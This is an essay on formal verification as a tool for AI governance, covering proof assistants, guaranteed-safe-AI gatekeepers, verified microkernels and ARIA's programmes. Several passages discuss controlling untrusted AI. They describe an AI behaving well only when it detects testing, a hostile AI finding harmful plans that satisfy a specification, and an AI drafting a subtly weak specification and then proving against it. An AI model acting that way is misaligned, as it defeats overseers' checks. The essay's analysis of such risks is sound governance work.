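# Formal verification and machine-checkable reasoning as a basis for AI governance

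## What a formal proof establishes and what governance asks of it

Formal verification uses machine-checked logic to prove that a system, as modelled, satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. In testing, by contrast, an engineer runs the system on chosen inputs and checks the outputs. *Safe-by-Design in Engineering* points out that testing can never guarantee that software is free of errors, because engineers can try only a finite number of inputs, whereas a proof can hold for every possible input. Chip designers routinely use formal verification, and other engineers have applied it to cryptography and medical devices.

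Formal proof appeals to those governing AI because a regulator deciding whether to allow a system, an auditor reporting on one and a hospital buying one all need evidence they can check without taking the developer's word for it. They usually cannot get it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments of advanced AI rest on public information and public products, and warns against companies "checking their own homework". It grades audits on four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. At the highest, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

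Closing that gap is partly a job for technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. One of the capacities it lists is verification, which means checking a specific claim. Confirming or refuting a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset is verification, whereas finding out what data it used is assessment. This sense of verification is looser than the one in computer science. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the two. Its "verifiable claims" are falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely, while formal verification aims at certainty, subject to assumptions. Most of what a regulator wants to know about an AI system is of the looser kind. How much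 of it could be formally verified depends on what goes into a proof.

### System, environment and property

Anyone who wants a formal proof has to supply a model of the system, a model of the environment it will run in, and a specification, which is a precise statement of the property the system must have. For a device driver, to take an example from *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the environment might be a model of the operating system. If the property holds, the answer is yes, and some tools add a certificate, an object such as a proof that other people can check without repeating the search for it. If the property fails, the tool typically returns a counterexample, a run of the system that ends in a violation. (Tools also run out of time or memory and return nothing, which is common on large problems.)

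A positive verification result applies to the models, so it doesn't cover anything the environment model leaves out. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) notes that a faithful and precise environment model is difficult or even impossible to provide in some settings. The gap between the model and the real environment may be small for a device driver, but it can be most of the problem for an AI system that talks to patients or drives in traffic.

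In model checking, an engineer builds a model that defines every possible execution of the system, and a tool checks the property against all of them, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes. The classic version needs a finite number of states, and that number grows fast as the system gets larger. Thirty on/off switches already give more than a billion combinations.

A solver is a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied. To prove a property with one, the engineer asks it to find an input on which the program runs as written and the property fails. If no input satisfies those constraints, the property holds. This method requires trusting the solver. Z3 and CVC5, two widely used solvers, each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and nobody has formally verified either, according to *From Finite Enumeration to Universal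 Proof* (2026), a paper on cryptographic hardware. Earlier work on the same problem ran 363 queries through both solvers, and they agreed on all of them. That is reassuring, but the result covered only one value of a key parameter. The 2026 paper's proof covers all values, and its core theorems require trust in only one tool, a much smaller program.

That smaller program is the kernel of Lean, a proof assistant. People, and increasingly AI systems, use proof assistants to write proofs that a computer can check step by step. In Lean, a statement is a type, in the programmer's sense of a kind of data, and a proof is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the expression has the claimed type, which *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) calls a mechanical task. The kernel does this check. Everything else in a proof assistant, including the automation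 that helps people find proofs, can be buggy without doing harm, because the kernel rejects invalid proofs regardless of their source.

The de Bruijn criterion is the idea that a small checker should guarantee the mathematics. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) reports that HOL Light's checker, or kernel, is only several hundred lines long, and that some well-known provers, including PVS and ACL2, have no such kernel. The kernel itself also needs checking. *Lean4Lean* (2024) names testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification as the main ways to gain confidence in a kernel, and contributes a reimplementation for Lean. A sceptical regulator could run the same proof through two checkers written by different people.

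### A pump that cannot exceed its limit

Suppose a drug pump takes its dose requests from some other program, perhaps a machine-learning model that nobody can verify. Let M be the most the patient may receive during a treatment, and let "total" be the amount delivered so far, starting at zero. At each request the pump delivers

min(request, M − total)

which is the requested dose or whatever remains of the allowance, whichever is smaller. Requests are never negative. With M at 10 mg, requests for 6, 3 and 5 mg lead to deliveries of 6, 3 and 1, and every later request leads to nothing.

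The property to prove is that the total never exceeds M, after any number of requests of any size. Tests cannot cover that. Induction can:

- At the start the total is 0, which does not exceed M.
- Suppose the total does not exceed M before some request. The pump adds min(request, M − total), which is never larger than M − total. The new total is therefore at most total + (M − total), which is M.

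The property holds at the start and every request preserves it, so it always holds. The argument doesn't depend on the machine-learning model, so the bound would hold even if the model were badly trained or under an attacker's control.

The argument also does not depend on the assumption that requests are not negative. That assumption keeps the recorded total from falling. Without it, a request for −4 mg when the allowance is used up would lower the record from 10 mg to 6 mg, although no pump can draw the drug back out of the patient. A further request for 4 mg would then go through. The record would read 10 mg and the theorem would still be true, but the patient would have received 14 mg.

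Other gaps lie outside the logic. The proof is still valid if a nurse types 100 instead of 10 for M. Whether 10 mg is safe for a frail patient already taking a sedative is a question for pharmacology. If the pump takes its total from a flow sensor that reads 10% low, the patient can receive a little over 11 mg before the record reaches 10 mg.

*Early Validation of High-level System Requirements* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of problem in the published requirements for a patient-controlled painkiller pump, which researchers wrote at the request of the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for industry. The pump gives a slow background flow, and the patient can press a button for an extra dose. The requirements set a maximum dose over a moving window of time and required the pump to refuse any extra dose that would exceed it, but they set no limit on the background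 flow. Shortly after start-up, the window still includes time before the pump was running, when the patient received no drug, so the pump grants extra doses almost up to the maximum. As that time drops out of the window, the background flow continues and takes the patient over the limit.

The authors of the requirements confirmed that the omission was unintentional. Software that provably met every requirement as written would have had the same hole. Vašíček's team added the missing rule and their search then found no overdose, though Vašíček and colleagues are careful to add that this is not a proof that none is possible. (They also found an alarm that was due after 10 seconds on one page and after a minute on another.)

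The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For the toy pump, it includes the figure for M, the assumption about requests, the sensor, the match between exact arithmetic in the proof and rounded arithmetic on the chip, the compiler, the processor and the kernel. Computer scientists often use the similar term "trusted computing base" for the kernel alone, which is the item on this list least likely to cause harm.

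A good verification project writes down its trusted base, meaning what it relies on without proof, and few claims about AI safety are as explicit. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) covers software from StarkWare, whose product certifies on a blockchain that a program ran to completion. Trusting such a certificate depends on four links: finishing the program must imply the claim people care about, the compiler must preserve the program's meaning, a large set of equations must have a solution only if the compiled program finishes, and the cryptography must show that the solution exists. The paper's proof concerns the third link. It leaves some of the surrounding code out of the model and states that code's correctness as a hypothesis of the theorem, so anyone relying on the result can see what remains to be checked by other means.

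### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1951, concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property, so readers who remember the theorem may suspect that proving things about AI is hopeless.

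Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give the intuition for AI. Given a verifier that is supposedly always right, one could write a program that contains a copy of it, runs that copy on the program's own code, and does the opposite of the verdict. The program produces a harmful output if the verdict is "safe" and only harmless outputs if it is "unsafe", so the verifier is wrong about this program whichever verdict it gives.

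The theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. People can still prove a particular program correct, as the pump shows, or build a program in a form that makes the proof easy, and a regulator can still reject programs submitted without a proof. Melo and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and recommend assembling AI systems from operations already proved to have the property. They add that an ordinary neural network with inputs of fixed size always finishes its computation, so in principle one could check it on every input. In practice, even a 300-bit input has about 10^90 possible values, which is too many to check. If the network runs inside a loop, as in an AI agent that keeps acting until it judges the task done, the computation is no longer guaranteed to finish unless the designer caps the number of steps.

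In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite themselves. The preprint grants that a fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can determine in general, from a system's certified safety today, whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. That is correct, but again it only rules out an algorithm that works for all systems. A designer could let a system install a new version only when it comes with a proof that the version is safe. This rule would block some safe versions, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality or speed, but a regulator might well accept that sacrifice.

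### Correct, checkable and understandable

People who ask for AI whose reasoning they can "verify" often mean several things at once. Reasoning is correct if its conclusion follows from its premises. It is checkable by machine if it is written in a formal language, so that a kernel or solver can accept or reject each step. It is understandable if a person can follow why it works. A doctor's argument for a diagnosis may be correct and easy to follow, but no machine can check it as it stands. A proof of a million lines may pass the kernel without anyone understanding it. The reasoning a language model writes out in ordinary language can be easy to read but wrong, and it may not be what produced the answer.

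An unusual advantage of checkable reasoning for governance is that it does not matter who produced it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* explains that mathematicians have tended to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust, and that a Lean proof lets them build on a stranger's result. *Provably safe systems* (2023) applies this idea to AI. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so a powerful AI could find the proof, and people would need to understand only the specification and the checker.

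Specialists wrote the painkiller pump's specification in plain English as an example to others, and it still permitted an overdose. A kernel cannot catch this kind of mistake because it checks the proof, not whether the specification is right. As Avigad and colleagues observe, if a proof assistant defines multiplication incorrectly, a flawless proof that x times y equals y times x establishes nothing about multiplication. So although a regulator doesn't need to understand the proof, somebody has to understand the statement and be willing to answer for it.

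### What a proof can be about

Anyone who claims that an AI system is "verified" also needs to specify what the proof covers. It may cover the neural network itself, for instance by showing that its label for an X-ray stays the same under any change to the image smaller than a stated amount. It may cover the ordinary software around the network, such as the dose limiter, which works whatever the network requests. It may cover a single output, such as a program the model has written, which can be checked without any information about the model. Or it may cover an action, as when a payment agent proposes a transfer and a separate component confirms that it obeys the spending rules before letting it through. A proof about one of these does not apply to the others. Proving that one program is correct does not show that the model's next program will be, and proving that the pump's limiter works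 does not show that a patient will get a large enough dose.

There are three main positions on what governance should demand. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI would require proof that a system's effects on the world are safe. Such a proof would have to cover the network and its surroundings, and it would need a definition of harm. A more modest proposal is to leave the model unverified and formally verify the software and limits around it. Others would rely mainly on tests, audits and safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

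## The case for requiring proof that an AI system's effects are safe

Anyone who builds an airliner, a nuclear plant or a pacemaker has to show that it is safe before it is used. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical, and that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. According to the paper, tests alone cannot supply this evidence, but a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm might. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification.

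These guarantees would cover outcomes, such as whether the patient on the drug pump is safe, as well as the dose the pump records. To prove them, someone first has to describe mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.

### Why advocates of proof distrust testing

Developers commonly test a model on a finite list of questions, estimate how often its answers are unsafe, and release it if the rate is low enough. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) objects that a clean result is little evidence about questions that are not on the list. Users also build models into larger programs that call them repeatedly, which creates far more situations than any list covers. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe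 outcome stays below a limit for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones.

Statistical testing can provide strong evidence of safety when conditions are stable. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, and three million miles without a failure would give about 95% confidence. But this holds only while the roads stay like the test roads, and human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them. Test results are also less reliable when a system faces attackers, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The hardest case is a system that can tell a test from real use and behaves well only in the test, because more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

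Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports their case for theory more than their case for formal proof, since engineers achieved this improvement without machine-checked logic.

### World model, specification and verifier

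Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one equipped with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, detailed enough to predict what would happen if the AI took a given action. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier establishes how well the AI meets the specification in the modelled world.

Let π be the AI's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and m the world model. The specification gives a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. The verifier calculates or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies within agreed limits. Under the proposal, the public would have a say in those limits.

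They grade the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weak options | Middle of the scale | Strongest options |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect, perhaps drafted by AI, that human experts have fully audited | A model proved faithful to the laws of physics, or a property that holds in every possible world |
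| Specification (levels 0–7) | None, or a panel of human judges | Hand-written rules for a few properties, or logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some terms | Hand-written rules for safety in general, or a complete account of what people want |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | None, or ad hoc tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would eventually cover every input | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, or a proof short enough for people to read |

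They think only levels 8 to 10 of the verifier scale give strong guarantees. Level 8 is a search that, whenever it stops, can give a measure of how much it has left uncovered. Producing such strong guarantees takes scarce specialist labour even for ordinary software, so they suggest training an AI to do it. That AI would see only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, so it would learn little about the outside world.

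Few of the properties that matter to a regulator can hold in every possible world, as the top of the world-model scale requires. The pump's bound comes close because it holds whatever the environment does, but it can do so only because it leaves out patients. A guarantee about harm needs a model of the people who might be harmed, and that model can be wrong. For a system that diagnoses disease, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a model of the human body and another of the environmental factors that contribute to illness.

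Proponents answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough by including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This standard is demanding because the guarantee weakens with each step. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, it falls to about 90% after 1,000 steps. Keeping the total risk from model error below one in 10,000 over those 1,000 steps would take an error rate of about one in ten million per step.

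They also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans against humanity would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. Such models may be possible, but one might exist only inside the AI, where nobody could audit it. They themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the model has to cover human behaviour. They reply more convincingly that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least requires people to write them down.

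### A limit on harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple gives an example of a quantitative specification. Put into words, it requires that

P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, but would not have if the AI did nothing) < 1/10,000

To test whether the AI causes harm, an evaluator fixes every uncertain factor, such as the weather and equipment faults, and runs the world model twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The case counts against the AI if someone who is harmed in the first run is unharmed in the second. The specification limits how often this happens across all the ways the uncertain factors could turn out.

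Suppose an AI controls part of a power grid, and take 100,000 equally likely cases. If the AI does nothing, blackouts injure someone in 300 of them. If it acts, it prevents all of those injuries but causes an injury in 20 other cases. Injuries fall by more than 90%, yet the AI fails, because 20 in 100,000 is twice the limit. The rule counts the harm an AI causes and gives no credit for the harm it prevents. Some regulators would want that and others would not. (An AI that never does anything passes, which is one reason Dalrymple also wants a specification of success at the task.)

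The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is doing nothing, a car at speed may crash, and any injury to the passengers would then count as one they would have suffered anyway. Somebody has to choose a sensible baseline for each use and define "harm". Philosophers and computer scientists have formal theories of harm, but people disagree about the edge cases.

A simpler proxy for harm may be easier to define, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal conditions can stop doing so when a capable system searches for plans that score well on it. They see more promise in writing specifications for the whole system instead of its parts. For example, it is easier to specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian than to specify what counts as correctly recognising one.

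### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple designed the gatekeeper so that people could use a powerful AI without trusting it. It works as follows:

1. Human experts write the world model and the specification with the help of AI models of roughly human ability, and people review every change.
2. A more powerful AI proposes a plan, or a trained controller, for the task.
3. It also supplies a certificate showing that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below the limit for every starting condition the world model allows.
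4. A small checker, itself formally verified, tests the certificate against the world model and the specification.
5. If the checker accepts the certificate, the plan runs. If not, the plan does not run, and any counterexample goes into another round of training.

An invalid certificate fails the check whether the powerful AI that produced it is mistaken or hostile. But a hostile AI could still find a plan that satisfies the specification and causes harm that the specification or the world model left out. The people who write the specification and the world model therefore have to anticipate plans that an AI cleverer than they are could find.

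Proving in advance that a controller is safe in every situation may be too hard. Dalrymple describes another version in which the checker works during operation. Before each action, it must confirm that a simple backup controller could very likely still bring the system to a safe state afterwards. If it cannot confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

For example, an AI might be driving a warehouse cart at 2 metres per second. The cart can slow down by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. A person is standing 3.2 metres ahead. The AI proposes to keep going for half a second, which covers 1 metre and leaves 2.2 metres. That is enough to stop, so the checker allows it. The AI then proposes the same again, which would leave only 1.2 metres. The checker blocks this, the backup applies the brakes, and the cart stops 20 centimetres from the person. The proof is by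 induction, like the one for the pump. The cart can stop safely at the start, and the checker allows only actions after which it still can.

Whether the cart stops in time doesn't depend on the AI's reasons for continuing, but it does depend on whether the floor is wet. If a wet floor makes the brakes half as effective, the cart needs 4 metres to stop and hits the person, even though every certificate was valid. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a runtime monitor that switches to the backup when it detects signs that the world model is wrong.

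The certificates also assumed that the person would stand still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a range of things people might do and requiring safety for all of them, instead of predicting what people will do. If the person may walk towards the cart at 1.5 metres per second, they cover 3 metres in the two seconds the cart takes to stop, so the cart has to start braking at least 5 metres away. The guarantee then also covers a person who walks, but the cart will stop much more often.

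### Building the check into hardware

A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI that someone runs without it, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. In *Provably safe systems*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, propose processors that would run software only after checking an attached proof that it meets a stated specification. Attaching such proofs to software is called proof-carrying code, an idea that dates from the 1990s.

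They would extend this to other dangerous machines. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the software would not design the virus without proof that it was safe for humans, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not take off. They would begin with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

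Tegmark and Omohundro compare the resulting system to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy government experts before it can sell a product. Society would still agree on the standards, but enforcement would be automatic, because every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to build in the check. There would also be a formal procedure, such as a vote, for changing the rules. Much of the hardware does not exist yet. Chips that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them are a start, but they list provable tamper detection and provably accurate sensors among the unsolved problems.

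Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of large neural networks such as language models are too messy to verify directly, so they propose that networks discover useful algorithms and AI tools rewrite these as ordinary software with proofs attached. They expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks are especially good at learning algorithms, not at running them. This is the most speculative part of the proposal. As evidence, they cite progress in understanding pieces of networks, which falls far short of converting a whole language model into readable code.

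The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation fitting a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. According to this argument, because a computer has a finite number of states, if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way to violate safety, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find it.

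This argument works for a machine that the axioms describe completely. It does not show that anyone can find an existing proof, which may be impossibly long, and a system that nobody has proved safe may still be safe. The argument is more persuasive as a warning about evidence. If an adversary is much better than the testers at finding flaws, it is not very reassuring that the testers found none.

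### What regulators and rivals would gain

Requiring proof would appeal to a regulator largely because the developer would have to state its assumptions. An official who cannot understand a neural network can still ask why the world model assumes a dry floor. Dalrymple and colleagues add that outsiders could debate the specification, which is impossible if a company trains and tests its system in secret.

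Checking a proof takes much less work than finding one, so a small agency could check a proof that cost the developer a fortune, though it would still have to judge the model and the specification for itself. (One checker that *Provably safe systems* cites has only 300 lines of code.) Costs might fall for developers too. They have to pay for a thorough set of tests again with each new system, but they could reuse specifications and verification tools, and the savings would reduce the temptation to cut corners.

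The same features could help rivals who do not trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues note that countries ratified several nuclear treaties largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. A company or government could likewise check a competitor's certificate against rules both had accepted, if it could also confirm that the certificate belonged to the system in use.

Dalrymple supports this with a simple model of two rivals. Each chooses between a safe path, on which it uses highly capable AI only with quantitative guarantees, and the mainstream path without them. He assumes a 50% chance of a catastrophic accident on the mainstream path and 0.6% on the safe one, and that the safe path brings in about a sixth of the economic value for ten years. Winning the race on the mainstream path without an accident is worth 1, and an accident is worth 0. One side's expected payoffs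 are then:

| | Rival takes the safe path | Rival takes the mainstream path |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe path | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Takes the mainstream path | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each side does better by matching its rival: taking the safe path yields 0.66 rather than 0.51 if the rival does the same, and racing yields 0.28 rather than 0.08 if the rival races. Once both have made the same choice, neither gains by switching alone. A way to verify each other's choices could therefore help them reach the better outcome, in which both take the safe path.

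A lot depends on the 50% figure, which Dalrymple chose to represent minimal confidence either way. If the risk on the mainstream path is below about a third and his other assumptions are unchanged, racing becomes the better choice even against a cautious rival.

### ARIA's programme and its authors' views today

Dalrymple wrote his thesis as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder of ambitious research, which backed the programme with £59 million. He set out to challenge the beliefs that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that AI systems meeting such a specification could not compete, and that nobody would use them. The programme was to produce tools for writing world models and checking certificates, methods for training AI systems that can pass those checks, and industry trials.

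Success meant that an AI system with quantitative guarantees outperformed existing operations, and was more robust, in at least one narrow domain. The candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and designing clinical trials. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose outcomes are not too sensitive to small changes in starting conditions. Those are sensible criteria for a first demonstration, but they favour domains where a world model is easiest to build. Success on the electricity grid would therefore be little evidence that the approach works for an AI that gives advice to the public.

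He also thought success could be dangerous, because a method for building AI that reliably obeys any specification would work for a malicious specification too. He therefore wanted the machine-learning work done under tight security, with a diverse board deciding what to release.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, now directs the programme. In her new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she still wants specifications that limit harm compared with doing nothing. But she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and has turned the programme towards tools for verified software and hardware.

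Dalrymple's view has moved further. According to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he still regards proof infrastructure as essential but no longer finds global coordination on the safe use of AI plausible. He now hopes that well-aligned AI systems will recognise shared ideas of the good and cooperate against bad systems. His reason, quoted in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, is that AI systems seem to become capable most efficiently by learning nearly all human concepts, which makes it much easier than he had thought to get them to behave well.

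Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. If that were the accident risk in his 2024 model, each side would do better by racing, whatever the other did. His new estimate weakens his own argument that rivals would agree to the safe path. It does not weaken his objection to testing, and his 16 co-authors may not share his optimism.

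## The case for proving the software around an unverified model

An AI model produces text or numbers, and ordinary software turns them into a file, a payment or a command to a drug pump. Some researchers therefore leave the model unverified and write proofs about the software around it. They want to verify the operating system and network code the model runs on, the programs it writes, and the limits it works within.

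These proofs are about code and processors, so they don't need a mathematical description of people or weather. Engineers can define precisely what it means for one program to read another program's memory without agreeing on what counts as harm. As with the drug pump's limit, the proofs hold whatever the model does.

Supporters of this approach accept that it guarantees nothing about what passes through a permitted channel. For example, a verified operating system displays dangerous medical advice exactly as it displays good advice.

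### The microkernel and the helicopter

The main precedent is seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and controls which programs may communicate. All other software, including camera and network card drivers, runs outside the microkernel with only the permissions granted to it.

Researchers in Australia completed the main proof in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. They wrote an abstract specification of what each kernel operation should do, then proved that the C code behaves only in ways the specification allows. This rules out whole classes of programming error that attackers commonly exploit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that the specification prevents programs from reading or changing memory without permission. The original proof assumed that the compiler, the processor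 and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. The proofs about secrecy do not cover information that leaks through timing.

The US defence research agency DARPA had professional attackers test software of this kind. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017 and began with a small quadcopter. The attackers could easily take over the original version. Researchers then rebuilt the software, proving some components and writing much of the rest in languages that exclude common memory errors. Given the source code and six weeks, the attackers could not take control of the rebuilt version.

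A later test used Boeing's Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Engineers installed seL4 on its mission computer and ran older, unverified software on top of it in separate compartments. The attackers started with full control of one compartment, a Linux system that handled the camera. They could crash it, but they could not escape it or disturb the flight. This test is the closest parallel to AI, because seL4's guarantee would be the same if the compartment held a model that nobody understood.

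The proofs covered only part of the quadcopter's flight software, so an opinion piece in Defense One (2025) overstates the result when it calls the software "unbreakable". Skilled attackers failed to break it in six weeks, which is a much more demanding test than most software ever faces, but still a test rather than a proof. The published account that ARIA cites also comes from the DARPA managers who ran the programme. One of them, Kathleen Fisher, was ARIA's incoming chief executive when ARIA turned its own programme in this direction.

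### What a verified line of code costs

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) counts around 165,000 lines of proof for seL4's 8,700 lines of C, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. ARIA's call for cybersecurity proposals puts the effort at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, which matches the count for C and assembly combined. That is roughly one and a half lines of code per person per working day. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years.

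The real figure could be worse. Donaldson, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, cites a study of large verification projects which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. Changes also take a lot of work: when the seL4 team added one new feature to the kernel, proving everything again took about a person-year.

Solvers reduce the manual work, but a small edit unrelated to a property can make its proof fail or time out, because the solver searches by rules of thumb that depend on how the question is phrased. Engineers working on verified authorisation software at Amazon's cloud division report that this problem became bad enough to delay releases.

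Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to fuzzing, where software is run on many randomly generated inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing gives no guarantees, but it found real bugs in programs of millions of lines, and developers fixed them. He has now returned to proof because of AI. He had never used Lean, but with a model's help he quickly completed a sizeable proof in it, and he considers the leading models of late 2025 a sharp improvement on earlier ones.

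ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications as broader evidence. Given only a specification, off-the-shelf language models produced a program and an accepted proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools rely on a solver. The rate was 44% in Verus, a similar system for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Newer models probably do better. But the tested models did not have to write the specifications, and success on separate exercises is weak evidence that they could handle a large program whose parts depend on each other.

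A harder trial uses code that people already run. WireGuard is widely used software for encrypted connections between machines. *High Voltage*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes an attempt to verify the part of WireGuard's Linux version that sets up a connection. Galois is working with Math, Inc. on a compressed schedule, with funding from the research organisation RAND. The target is about 1,200 lines, which would take roughly three and a half person-years at seL4's rate. If AI cuts that to weeks, it will remove much of the old objection that verification takes too much labour, at least for small and critical pieces of code. Anthropic and Theorem have likewise worked on proofs for open-source libraries.

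### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA set aside £18m for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that gatekeepers would need. It funded a first round of teams to prepare full proposals, then cancelled the competition shortly before the final applications were due. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, he agreed.

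The £18m went to tools instead. In the programme's second thesis, Ammann describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs in parallel, while people review the parts that need judgement. She also doubted that agreement on gatekeepers would come in time, a second reason for the change that Dalrymple had not raised in the interview. ARIA would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient.

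The change makes sense given that forecast. Gatekeepers depend on wide adoption, but a power company that installs a verified firewall is better protected even if no other company does. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall of this kind for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

One of ARIA's reasons concerns who will build AI that is good at proofs, and the other concerns politics. Neither shows that proofs about software are enough to make AI safe. The purpose has also shifted. A verified firewall protects a hospital from an attacker who uses AI, but it doesn't stop the hospital's own AI from recommending the wrong treatment. Ammann still hopes to reach medical devices, energy and transport later, when the tools are better.

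She leaves open how much help ARIA can get from AI that it does not trust. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which AI will also help to write. An AI could draft a subtly weak specification and then produce a valid proof that the software meets it.

### The cybersecurity programme

In a £20m funding call opened in May 2026, ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage only because of how people build software today. An attacker succeeds by finding an input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If engineers specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists. ARIA adds that this work has become urgent because AI is now good at finding flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and the later Claude Mythos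 Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Under ARIA's plan, three to six "blue teams" will build and verify important software, with about £2.5m to £3.5m each, while an independent "red team" attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and proves for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the work throughout, so it can prepare before its week begins. The software comes with proofs, but ARIA still wants it attacked because a specification may be incomplete and an assumption may fail in use. ARIA also requires the teams to publish all their specifications and proofs.

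One set of targets is the software that runs AI models for their users. A flaw there could expose one customer's data to another or let a thief copy the model. Donaldson is now working on such software in Keystone, a project that ARIA funds at Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL. The first projects under the call were scheduled for September 2026, but in early December ARIA still said on its programme page that it would announce the successful teams "in the coming months". It is therefore too soon to know whether software with AI-written proofs will resist attack as well as software with hand-written proofs did in HACMS.

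People who work on AI security see proof as one priority among several. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. Detailed permissions for AI agents ranked third for importance, and hardware that protects a model while it is running ranked fourth. Formal verification of security properties, such as a proof that an AI cannot copy itself or its data out of a system, ranked ninth. It was also not among the six priorities considered most cost-effective. Even ninth place may be slightly generous, since one author, as the paper discloses, co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents and could benefit from the recommendation.

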